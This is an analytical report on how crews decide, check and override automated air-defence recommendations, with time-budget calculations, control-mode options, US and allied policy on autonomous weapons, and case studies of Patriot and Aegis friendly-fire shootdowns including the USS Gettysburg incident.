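Outside air defence, the Army has started teaching soldiers to use an AI-enabled command system that detects, tracks and flags targets. *MCCoE supports 166th RSG C2 system acceleration for upcoming missions* (Clowser, 2026) describes training for a support unit in Puerto Rico in June 2026. The curriculum has a two-hour overview for senior leaders, a six-hour course for basic operators and a 40-hour course for soldiers who build applications. The operator course concentrated on mapping and arranging layers of data. Six hours may be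 enough to learn the controls, but it leaves little time for soldiers to practise repeatedly with both correct and incorrect flags, which they would need to do to judge the system's output.

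## Procedures for deciding, checking and overriding

A trained operator may judge a recommendation correctly but lack the authority or time to act on it. Before a track appears, orders and procedures have largely settled who may order a shot, which targets qualify, how much the software does on its own and what the crew must check first.

### What a crew may do with a recommendation

Engagement authority is the right of a stated level of command to order a weapon fired. If a battery has it, the tactical control officer can act on the aid's recommendation at once; otherwise the officer must pass the recommendation up to a headquarters and wait for an answer. Hawley explains that Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control, so the headquarters may belong to another service.

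The rules of engagement set the conditions for firing, including what evidence counts as identification. Within those rules, a commander can loosen or tighten control from hour to hour by changing the weapon control status, of which American and NATO forces use three.

| Status | What the crew may fire at | If the aid labels a track "unknown" | If the aid labels a track "hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
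| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | Must hold fire | May fire if the label meets the identification rules |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | Must hold fire | Must hold fire unless ordered to shoot |

A crew can normally defend itself under all three. Self-defence criteria define the behaviour that justifies firing, such as a missile flying towards the battery, and a crew that sees such behaviour can fire without asking anyone.

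Weapons control statuses roughly set how sure a crew must be that a track is hostile before it fires. Weapons free suits airspace with hardly any friendly aircraft, where an unknown track is probably an enemy. Weapons tight suits busy airspace, where an unknown track is more likely to be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The right status can change within an hour, for example when a friendly strike force flies home.

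These limits do not protect a friendly aircraft if the aid's label alone satisfies them. Hawley describes the Tornado shootdown as a permissible self-defence engagement, because the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Weapons hold would have permitted the same shot. To restrain a crew whose aid is wrong, the rules must require evidence besides the label, such as what a second radar shows or whether a friendly flight is due on that route.

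### Choosing a control mode

Dense friendly traffic is a reason to have a human review each shot, because more of the aid's proposed shots will be wrong. But a short warning time weighs against review, because delaying a correct shot too long has the same effect as blocking it.

The type of threat also matters because it determines how fast the target arrives and how easily the software confuses it with an aircraft. The settings below are suggestions based on this reasoning.

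| Situation | Reasonable setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles, with no friendly aircraft in the area | Automatic, within criteria that people set beforehand | Too little time for review |
| Cruise missiles, in airspace closed to friendly aircraft | Semi-automatic; automatic if many arrive together | A crew can check one or two tracks, but not 20 |
| Cruise missiles, with friendly aircraft nearby | Manual identification, semi-automatic engagement | A wrong label is more likely and more costly |
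| Aircraft and slow drones | Manual identification and a human decision to fire | There is usually more time, and confusion is most likely |

The Army's manual is stricter about cruise missiles, against which it requires manual mode.

A crew that chooses the mode by threat type alone relies on the classification it may need to check. For example, a false ballistic missile track would lead the crew to choose automatic mode. A safer rule adds a condition that does not depend on the classifier. It might allow automatic fire only if commanders have closed the airspace to friendly flights or another source has reported a launch.

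Such conditions are hard to apply to Patriot's automatic mode because it is, in Hawley's words, "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". A more selective system would let a commander permit automatic fire only at ballistic missiles descending towards one airfield, use automatic identification everywhere else, and forbid automatic fire in the corridor that returning aircraft use. Aegis's stored rule sets already allow some of this.

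With selective modes, crews may lose track of which settings are on. Three threat types, four areas and two functions (identification and engagement) make 24 settings, each of which could be on or off. In 2003 a single forgotten combination, launchers on standby with the software in automatic, caused an unintended launch. An army would probably do better to give crews three or four tested presets, keep the active one permanently on the display and have each new shift read it aloud.

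Commanders could also use area limits to confine automatic fire to the conditions in which engineers have tested a learned classifier. ARI, an American policy group, reported in 2026 that Project Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in imagery, was trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan and proved of little use over Ukraine. The programme had to gather images from there. An air defence classifier works mostly from radar data, so the comparison is loose, but moving one to a different coast or climate could cause similar trouble.

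### A time budget for one missile

A crew can work out in advance which checks it will have time for. Let *R*_d be the range at which the radar detects a missile, *R*_i the range at which the defenders want to hit it, and *v* its speed. Let *t*_c be the time the software needs to track and classify it, and *t*_f the interceptor's flight time. The crew then has

(*R*_d − *R*_i) / *v* − *t*_c − *t*_f

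seconds in which to check, decide and fire.

In an illustrative case, radar detects a cruise missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, so it would arrive in 100 seconds. To hit it 6 kilometres away, the defenders must intercept it within 80 seconds. Tracking and classification take 15 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 10, which leaves 55 seconds to decide whether to fire.

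Two 15-second cross-checks fit into that time and leave the officer 25 seconds to decide and give the order. A 60-second call to higher command does not fit, even if the crew does nothing else.

| Change to the example | Seconds left for the crew | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | Two checks, with 25 seconds to decide |
| Hills hide the missile until it is 20 km away | 22 | One check, with 7 seconds to decide |
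| Another unit's radar detects it at 50 km | 122 | Two checks and the call, with 32 seconds to decide |
| The missile flies at 600 m/s | 15 | One check, with no time to decide |
| Two missiles arrive together | 55 for both | One check on each, with 25 seconds for both decisions |
| The crew reserves 20 seconds for a second shot | 35 | Two checks, with 5 seconds to decide |

Earlier detection helps human judgement here more than any rule about calling headquarters. The network connecting different units' radars could therefore give a crew time to consult, provided the crew can trust the track from a distant radar.

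The call would also fit in the original example if someone made it while the software was still classifying the track. The crew has to fire within 70 seconds of detection, so a 60-second call started at detection would leave 10 seconds. But the caller would have to report every new track before knowing what it was. The battery that shot down the Tornado was monitoring up to 50 tracks, and calls about all of them would have jammed the line. Headquarters and the battery could instead agree in advance which few tracks justify an immediate call, such as anything flying straight at a defended base.

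Planners also need to allow for slow checks. If a check usually takes 15 seconds but sometimes takes 30, two slow checks in a row will take 60 seconds and the crew will fire too late. Armies therefore need to measure how long real crews take under a realistic workload. Jones and colleagues, who derived their decision times from the length of their scenarios, list human decision timing as a subject for future work.

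ARI wants Congress to pass a law giving a human at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon engages a target. According to ARI, people need about three seconds to build even a basic understanding of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task is quite different from a radar operator's. Five seconds would let an operator read the display but not consult anyone. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would presumably include most missile defence.

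The Ministry of Defence estimated that the operator in the Tornado shootdown had about a minute to decide. That was probably enough time for a crew with a direct line to its battalion to ask one useful question. ARI's account overstates the time pressure by giving the operator less than ten seconds, which would have made any check impossible. It cites Hawley, whose report does not contain that figure.

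### Deciding before a ballistic missile arrives

The same calculation shows why people have to make most of their decisions about ballistic missiles in advance. Suppose, again for illustration, that a missile approaches at 2,000 metres per second, the radar detects it at 100 kilometres and the defenders want to hit it at 20 kilometres. The missile covers the 80 kilometres between in 40 seconds. Tracking takes 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 15, which leaves the crew 15 seconds to decide. One cross-check would use all of that time, and if four missiles arrived together, the crew would have less than four seconds for each.

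A commander and technical staff can still apply human judgement to automatic fire by setting its criteria before an attack. They can decide what speed, angle of descent and predicted impact point a track must have. They can also define the area where automatic fire applies and name who may switch it off. They should then test the criteria against recordings of friendly flights to see whether any would have met them. Such a test might have shown that a returning jet could meet Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

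The criteria may also require a second source of evidence, which would prevent wrong shots but also some right ones. Suppose a second radar confirms 95 per cent of real missiles and 1 per cent of false tracks. Requiring its confirmation would stop 99 per cent of wrong shots and 5 per cent of right ones. If a wrong shot and a missed missile do equal harm, the requirement helps only when more than about 5 per cent of the tracks that meet the other criteria are false. Radio interference on the scale that Patriot units met in 2003 might justify it. On a quiet day with clean radar data, it would mainly stop shots at real missiles.

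A learned classifier has no written thresholds for a commander to adjust, but the commander can place fixed rules around its output. For example, a rule could block automatic fire at anything below a certain speed, however the classifier labels it. Engineers could inspect and test that rule even if they could not explain the classifier.

Criteria also go out of date. An enemy may introduce a faster missile, or planners may move a friendly air route under the defended area. If each set expires after, say, a day, somebody has to review it before automatic fire can continue, but a busy staff may renew the old criteria without reading them.

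A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, so the crew can still stop the engagement after launch. In the ballistic missile example, this gives them up to 15 more seconds to act on new evidence. The extra time will only help if someone is assigned to look for that evidence while everyone else watches the interceptor.

### Checks, challenges and overrides

A cross-check is most useful when its errors are independent of the aid's. If two independent checks each miss one false track in five, together they miss one in 25. If both rely on the same radar data, they may miss the same tracks, in which case the second check adds only delay. Shared data is easy to overlook on a network, where a neighbouring battery may show the suspicious track only because the first battery sent it. The operator should therefore ask whether the neighbour's own radar has detected the object.

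A person can also be the independent source. In Couch and Miller's description of in-the-loop control, the human works in parallel with the aid and may then choose between their own decision and the aid's. An operator could, for example, assess a track from its route and speed before looking at the software's label. This keeps the aid from influencing the operator's first judgement, but it takes time and may be impossible if the label appears together with the track. It also won't work if the operator can no longer identify aircraft without the aid.

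A spoken challenge makes one crew member justify the shot to another. Before the officer authorises it, the assistant might have to state the track's label, one piece of supporting evidence that did not come from the aid, and any evidence against the label. If the assistant has no independent evidence, the officer will at least hear that. But after the aid has been right 50 times, crews may recite the words without listening to them. Rank can also silence whoever should object, as it may have done on *Gettysburg*, where sailors did not challenge their captain forcefully enough. Crews also need fixed phrases with a single meaning; the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was ambiguous.

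Crews also need a rule for disagreements between a person and the aid. Always following the person would be a mistake, because the crew of the *Vincennes* overrode a correct identification and shot down an airliner. One possible rule is that when the disagreement is serious, the crew spends the remaining time on one more check. If the disagreement persists at the last moment for a successful intercept, the crew follows a default that the commander chose beforehand, based on the threat and the friendly traffic. However, operators may let time run out and leave the decision to the default. If the default is to fire, semi-automatic mode then works like automatic mode with a delay.

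Letting everyone veto a shot would stop more wrong shots but also more right ones. Suppose three people each independently stop half of the wrong shots and 2 per cent of the right ones. Together they stop 87.5 per cent of the wrong shots and almost 6 per cent of the right ones. A real crew would stop fewer wrong shots than this, because all three people see much the same picture. A universal veto may suit a crew watching airliners, but not one facing a large missile attack.

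Operators also need a working control to override the system. Couch and Miller list missing controls among the threats to human decision-making in human-AI teams, along with too little time, expertise or situation awareness. If the only way to stop one bad shot is to switch off all automatic fire, an operator under attack has good reason to hesitate.

Commanders should decide in advance what kinds of sensor degradation require the crew to revert to a more cautious setting. For example, the crew might turn off automatic identification if the IFF equipment is lost, and automatic fire in a sector that is being jammed. For an aid based on machine learning, the trigger should be the condition of the sensors rather than the aid's confidence score, which may stay high on unfamiliar data.

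Reversion to manual control fails if nobody knows that the sensor is broken. It may also give the crew much more work at the worst moment, and an enemy who learns what triggers it could jam a radar to slow the defence down. Against ballistic missiles, reversion could mean no defence at all. In that case it would be better to shrink the area of automatic fire or tighten its criteria.

The crew or the software should log each recommendation, the evidence on display, the control mode, the weapon control status, and who accepted or rejected the output and why. Automatic recording is better for times and settings, because knowing the result tends to change how people remember an engagement. A short spoken reason can supply what the software cannot record. A log of overrides alone is misleading because it omits every wrong recommendation that the crew accepted. Operators may give safe, uninformative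 reasons if they expect their commanders to use the log against them.

### When the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority

After the second American-caused loss in 2003, the Air Force took away all of the Patriot units' engagement authority, even in self-defence, according to Hawley. A battery could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

The rule about permission dealt directly with the Tornado case, in which the battery had fired in self-defence without asking anyone, and the Air Force might have recognised the track as a returning aircraft. It would have been a less certain remedy for the loss of the F/A-18. In Hawley's account that launch was unintended, so the rule alone would not have prevented it. The launchers also had to be unable to fire until approval arrived.

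The decision weakened missile defence. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get Air Force approval for a shot at a ballistic missile, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". In the illustrative time budgets, approval that takes 60 seconds arrives 45 seconds too late for the ballistic missile and 5 seconds too late for the cruise missile.

The rest of the war did not test the policy. Hawley reports that Patriot fired no more interceptors and that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The lack of further friendly-fire losses or missed missiles is therefore little evidence that central approval worked well or was harmless. With so many allied aircraft in the sky, the Air Force may well have made a reasonable choice, but it was relying on Iraq having few missiles left. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in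 place.

Commanders have options between full delegation and none. They could require central approval for firing at aircraft but let batteries fire at ballistic missiles on their own authority, though a battery could then fire at a false missile track without approval. A safer option would be to return authority to a battery for a few minutes when an independent source, such as a warning satellite, reports a launch towards its area. This would stop the battery from firing on its own authority at a false track when no launch had been reported. However, it would also leave the battery unable to defend against a missile whose launch nobody detected, and friendly aircraft would still be at risk during those minutes.

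The battery could also announce its intended target and fire unless headquarters objects in time. The crew does not have to wait for a reply, and headquarters still has a chance to recognise a friendly aircraft. If the radio is broken, though, the crew could mistake silence for consent. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only through a neighbour, so it would have had to test the link before using this procedure.

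### Official rules on human judgement

American law and policy have long required some human control over such weapons without stating how much. Hawley writes that Patriot and similar systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, decision makers thought "a warm body at the system's control station" met the requirement. The statute he cites calls for an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but it concerns strategic defences that attack ballistic missiles early in flight, whereas Patriot attacks them near the end.

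The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in January 2023. It requires commanders and operators to exercise an appropriate level of human judgement when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. ARI quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected. An operator can therefore move a Patriot battery from one category to the other by changing its mode.

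The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against urgent or saturation attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. For much of air and missile defence, the amount of human judgement therefore depends mainly on the procedures that commanders choose.

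The directive is under revision. President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and support faster adoption of AI. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of Washington Post reporting, describes the revision as still in progress after United Nations talks in Geneva in early September, so the 2023 version seems to have remained in force past the deadline.

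Other American doctrine has moved towards less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes joint targeting guidance that the military revised in April 2026. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless switching it on counts as the critical decision.

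O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force. Binding international rules are further away. Fakti.bg reports that the American and Russian delegations in Geneva had several clauses removed from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, including one that required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. Governments were due to decide in November whether to give the talks a formal mandate.

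Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive makes named senior people responsible for the risks of AI systems. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO members agreed six principles for the military use of AI in 2021 and kept them in a revised strategy in 2024. One of them, governability, includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of these policies sets a minimum decision time or a control mode for a given threat.

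ARI, drawing on work by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, gives a more usable account of what human judgement requires. Operators need to understand how the targeting system works, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's output. An inspector could test a crew against each of these conditions, which is hard to do with the word "appropriate".

Official principles also do not guarantee that a programme follows them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included software that identifies targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's 2021 tenets on responsible AI, though some projects were still at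 an early stage. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

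## Organisation, command climate and crew policy

A rule that requires a second opinion only helps if the second person is alert, knows the job and dares to disagree. Crews have little control over these conditions, because their service decides how many people stand each watch, how long they stay in the job, and what happens to someone who wrongly delays a shot.

### What a crew cannot decide for itself

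In December 2025 a senior US Navy official said that the Navy had 18,000 empty posts at sea, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025). The official also said that commanders do not certify a ship to deploy without enough people, training and equipment. Both statements can be true if "enough" people means well below a full crew. An understaffed crew has fewer people to check a track, and each of them has more to do.

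Time in post matters as much as numbers. Hawley complained in 2017 that the Army moved Patriot operators on before they became fully proficient. Suppose an operator needs *L* years to become an expert and leaves after *T* years. If recruitment is steady and nobody leaves early, the share of operators who are experts at any moment is

(*T* − *L*) / *T*.

Estimates from research on expertise put *L* at about two years of full-time practice. With two-year postings, the force would have no experts. With three-year postings a third of its operators would be experts, and with four-year postings half would be. If the Army filled two-person crews at random from the force with three-year postings, 56 per cent of crews would include at least one expert. Assigning at most one expert to each crew would raise that to 67 per cent. With four-year postings, every crew could have an expert.

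If soldiers have to leave the console to be promoted, the ambitious ones will leave at about the time they become most useful. An army could create senior operator posts so that they can advance without leaving, but it would then have fewer staff officers who had recently fought an air battle at a console.

The Navy has known about the dangers of fatigue for years. Breaking Defense reports that investigators found overwork and regular lack of sleep among the crews of two destroyers whose collisions with other vessels in 2017 killed 17 sailors. The Navy said it would fix the problem. In May 2025 the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* lost a jet when an arresting cable failed during a landing. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found fatigue had contributed to the crew cutting corners on maintenance. None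 of these accidents involved a decision aid. But checking an aid's output takes effort, so a tired operator is probably more likely to accept a label without checking it.

Crews also need permission to object. In the Navy, "forceful backup" means speaking up about a mistake, including a superior's, and persisting until someone responds. Suppose four people each have an even chance of noticing that a label is wrong. If everyone who notices speaks up, the crew catches the error 94 per cent of the time. If only one in five of those who notice dares to speak, it catches the error 34 per cent of the time. Doubling the crew to eight people who are equally reluctant to speak raises this only to 57 per cent, so adding staff helps less than having a captain who welcomes objections.

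### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Patriot and Aegis can each do nearly the whole job automatically, including firing, so Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army and Navy to see what difference organisation makes. The table follows their account, except for the Patriot crew size, which comes from CSIS.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who works on a track | Two to four people in the control station | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors, who can identify tracks by hand even in an autonomous mode |
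| Preferred way of fighting | Automatic engagement, by official guidance of 2002 | Decisions by people |
| Training | Rote drills | Warnings that parts of the system fail; responsibility placed on the sailors on watch |
| Characteristic error | Accepting a wrong label (2003) | Missing a correct one (1988) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army organised itself to favour the system's decisions and the Navy to favour human ones, but they don't say that either approach is right everywhere. They recommend that each organisation fit its policies to what the system can do and to its own goals, and review them when the technology changes. By that standard, the Army's default of automatic fire was poorly suited to airspace full of allied aircraft.

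The evidence on Navy training is weaker than the table suggests, because it comes largely from one 1991 manual. Kahn and colleagues quote the manual's closing passage to show that the Navy puts responsibility on people, but it tells sailors to train "until actions become almost second nature", which could equally describe the Army's drills. The manual's warning about faulty IFF equipment is better evidence of scepticism towards the machine, although it ends by telling sailors to assume the worst about a silent contact when time is short.

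### The *Vincennes*

The obvious test of the Navy's approach is the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot the airliner down during the Iran-Iraq war, killing nearly 300 people.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and showed it climbing after take-off. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, which would have fitted an attack.

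The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS *Stark*. These facts justified a higher estimate that any approaching aircraft was hostile. The altitude reading should have lowered that estimate because it showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending.

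In Kahn and colleagues' account, the *Vincennes* crew does not seem to have recognised the correct information from Aegis at all. The case is commonly described as people overruling a correct machine, but that implies someone considered the machine's answer and rejected it. An instruction to trust Aegis more would not have helped a crew that misread what it was showing. It might have helped to give one person the sole task of reading the altitude aloud twice, a few seconds apart, and saying whether it was rising or falling.

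Kahn and colleagues take the *Vincennes* shootdown to show that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress. This is less certain because the manual they cite appeared three years after the shootdown, and Aegis was new in 1988. The Navy may have come to stress human judgement partly because of the shootdown, through the decade of research that followed. If so, the shootdown is weak evidence of how well that emphasis works.

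### What two services can and cannot show

Two services took similar automation and built different crews, defaults and training around it. The technology therefore doesn't determine the organisation, and an army that buys a decision aid still has to make these choices.

The record of wrong shootdowns cannot establish which service was safer. The best-documented cases include two for each system. Patriot's two occurred within a few weeks in 2003, among 11 engagements, while Aegis's occurred 36 years apart, in 1988 and 2024. That looks better for the Navy, but a fair rate would require the number of shots each system proposed and the number of friendly aircraft that flew within range. According to Air Force Times, a chart in the Navy's investigation of the 2024 case lists more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage its forces since October 2023, but that figure does not show how often ships fired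 or what friendly aircraft were nearby.

The services also did different work. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander, argues that American doctrine on autonomous weapons favours human judgement because it developed mostly in peacetime. Montgomery writes that survival in war can require trust in the machine, and that a setting which is prudent on patrol can be fatal in battle. Her paper opens with an invented scene in which an Aegis destroyer sails past a Chinese-held reef with the system set to require permission before firing. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away. Because the scene is fictional, it is not evidence of how often this would happen.

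If she is right, some of the difference between the services may come from their missions. A Navy operating mostly among airliners and merchant ships has good reason to prefer human decisions, and might behave more like the Army after a few weeks of missile attacks. A stronger test would keep the service and the system constant. For example, the Navy could give half its Aegis crews one policy and half another, run them all through the same simulated attacks, and count both kinds of error.

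### The months before the *Gettysburg* shootdown

The Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in sustained combat as air and missile defence commander for the *Truman*'s strike group, coordinating the whole group's defence against air attack. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, it fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier and destroyed one. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation report in December 2025.

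The strike group's problems began before it deployed. The investigation found that the group had fewer chances to train together than expected, and that this "adversely impacted interoperability" between the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft, according to Task & Purpose. A strike group official told investigators that he would have liked a group sail of more than two days. The ships worked through a list and had no time to discover what did not work and try another way.

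Air Force Times reports that the cruiser *Gettysburg* and the carrier *Truman* were apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea after deploying in September 2024. *Gettysburg* joined *Truman* in the Red Sea on 18 December.

The ship could recognise friendly aircraft through IFF and through Link 16, a data link over which aircraft report their own positions, but both had been unreliable for weeks. According to the investigation, as quoted by TWZ, the IFF display sometimes showed stale information, omitted encrypted replies, or failed to match replies with tracks from the shared radar network. Air Force Times reports that the strike group did essentially nothing about the IFF failures.

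These faults all removed the evidence that would have labelled a friendly jet "friend", rather than labelling it "hostile". An operator who believed that IFF and Link 16 were working would treat the lack of that evidence as a sign of danger, when it was only a sign of broken equipment.

### The night of the shootdown

The carrier's aircraft took off to attack Houthi targets in Yemen at about 17:00 Zulu (UTC) on 21 December. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the written plan for the air wing's part in defending the group, and the plan had not reached every unit. Link 16 failed at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00.

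The Houthis responded sooner than the group expected, with drones and anti-ship missiles, so commanders sent some of the strike jets to help with the defence. *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. As the jets flew home, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

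While the jets were returning, the watch changed in the cruiser's combat information centre, where sailors run the air battle. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They saw the F/A-18s as unknown contacts, even though several other sources of information should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. The crew identified them as anti-ship missiles.

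Between 23:25 and 23:26 *Gettysburg* fired at both. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on the display where an enemy missile had supposedly been. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

That delay left a third jet at risk, because *Gettysburg* had targeted it too, but it did not cause the second shot, which followed the first by about a minute. The investigation also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot, though a minute is very little time to learn of a mistake, be sure of it and get an order through. A clearer opportunity came earlier, when someone could have told the new watch that IFF was broken and that jets were still in the air.

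### The Navy's findings and outside readings

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three contributing factors: too little integrated training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. In the investigation itself, the passage that calls the captain's decision imprudent also refers to the deficient IFF and Link 16 position reports, and to poor proficiency among watchstanders, the sailors on duty. The summary does not mention equipment, so someone who read only the summary would conclude that the failure was entirely human.

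The investigation severely criticised the crew, finding that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted by Task & Purpose. But it also described the captain as constrained by earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control.

Other statements come from journalists and outside experts. Breaking Defense writes that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is the outlet's paraphrase, but it fits the report's own words, quoted by Air Force Times, about an "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the equipment problems would have kept the ship from tracking aircraft properly. Kirk Lippold, who commanded USS *Cole* when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, asked whether cuts in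 maintenance and training money had contributed to the *Truman* group's aircraft losses. His question is reasonable, but it cannot be answered from the published findings.

Fatigue remains a possibility. The investigation says that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online says specifically that tiredness may have played a role.

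In the published accounts of the incident, the faults were in IFF, the data link and Aegis software, not in a learned aid, and the captain decided to fire. A learned classifier using the same IFF and Link 16 data would also have lacked the evidence that the jets were friendly, so the lesson about telling each watch which sensors are broken probably applies to learned aids too. The case does not show how a crew would treat a learned aid's recommendation.

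The *Gettysburg* case also complicates the comparison between the services. The *Vincennes* crew failed to use correct data from Aegis, while the *Gettysburg* crew trusted equipment that was not working. Both crews used the same family of systems and served in the Navy, which Kahn and colleagues describe as biased towards human judgement. The Navy's tradition, whatever it was, did not prevent either crew's error.

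### Friendly aircraft from another country

Coordination is harder between countries. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is a recent but unclear example. US Central Command at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says*. Later, NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported the same, but officials had not confirmed it at the time.

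Central Command does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service list all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. This settles that the losses were friendly fire but does not explain what caused them.

If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, the case still bears on how allies keep track of each other, but it is not evidence about ground-based air defence crews or their decision aids. A former US Air Force pilot quoted by NDTV said that the first step on an air defence mission is an IFF query, and that a missing reply alone does not justify firing. Nobody has said publicly whether the American jets had IFF switched on. The Kuwaitis were also tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

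In an earlier near miss, in February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea targeted an American Reaper drone by accident, according to the Business Insider article. The ship's missiles missed only because its radar malfunctioned.

Allies can reduce this risk before a battle by exchanging IFF codes and flight plans, and by agreeing on a radio channel that any of them can use to call a cease-fire. *Gettysburg* and the *Truman* belonged to the same navy and strike group but still failed to share the air wing's defence plan with every unit. A coalition has to share such plans across different languages, security rules and chains of command.

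### High-reliability organisations

High-reliability organisations do complex, dangerous work for years with few accidents. Kahn and colleagues note that researchers first studied the idea on aircraft carriers. Its premise is that people will always make mistakes, so an organisation should change the conditions in which they work. The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe five habits that these organisations share. The table compares these habits with Hawley's account of Patriot and the published findings on *Gettysburg*.

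| Habit | Patriot, up to 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating small failures as warnings | Great confidence after 1991 despite reports of near misses | IFF faults largely unaddressed |
| Resisting simple explanations | Crews learned to trust the system without question | Watchstanders assumed that IFF and Link 16 worked |
| Knowing what is happening now | A tactical director did not know or remember which mode his batteries were in | The new watch did not know that IFF was faulty |
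| Being ready to recover from surprises | Rote drills | Almost five minutes without an order to cease fire |
| Letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | Less experienced crews, with less training, after 1991 | Too little forceful backup for the captain |

By Hawley's account, Patriot units fell short on every item in the table, and in 2017 he thought the Army had fixed only some of these problems. But investigators looked hard for failures in both cases because something had gone wrong, which makes a table like this easy to fill in. Nobody has scored the Patriot batteries and Aegis ships that never shot down a friendly aircraft, and some of them may have had the same weaknesses and avoided an accident by luck.

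Crews with short postings can still be highly reliable. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s, found that their crews turned over constantly and that the ships coped by training all the time. A carrier's deck crew launches and recovers aircraft day after day, so newcomers get a lot of practice and see the result of each mistake almost at once. A Patriot crew may go years without firing at a real target. It would have to get most of that experience from simulators, and rapid turnover would harm it more.

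The main objection to the model is that nobody can create such a culture by order. The *Gettysburg* case strongly supports this. According to the investigation, the group's sailors failed to speak up and give the forceful backup that was "expected, trained on, and certified". And although the model came from carriers, the carrier *Truman*'s group had four serious mishaps in one deployment.

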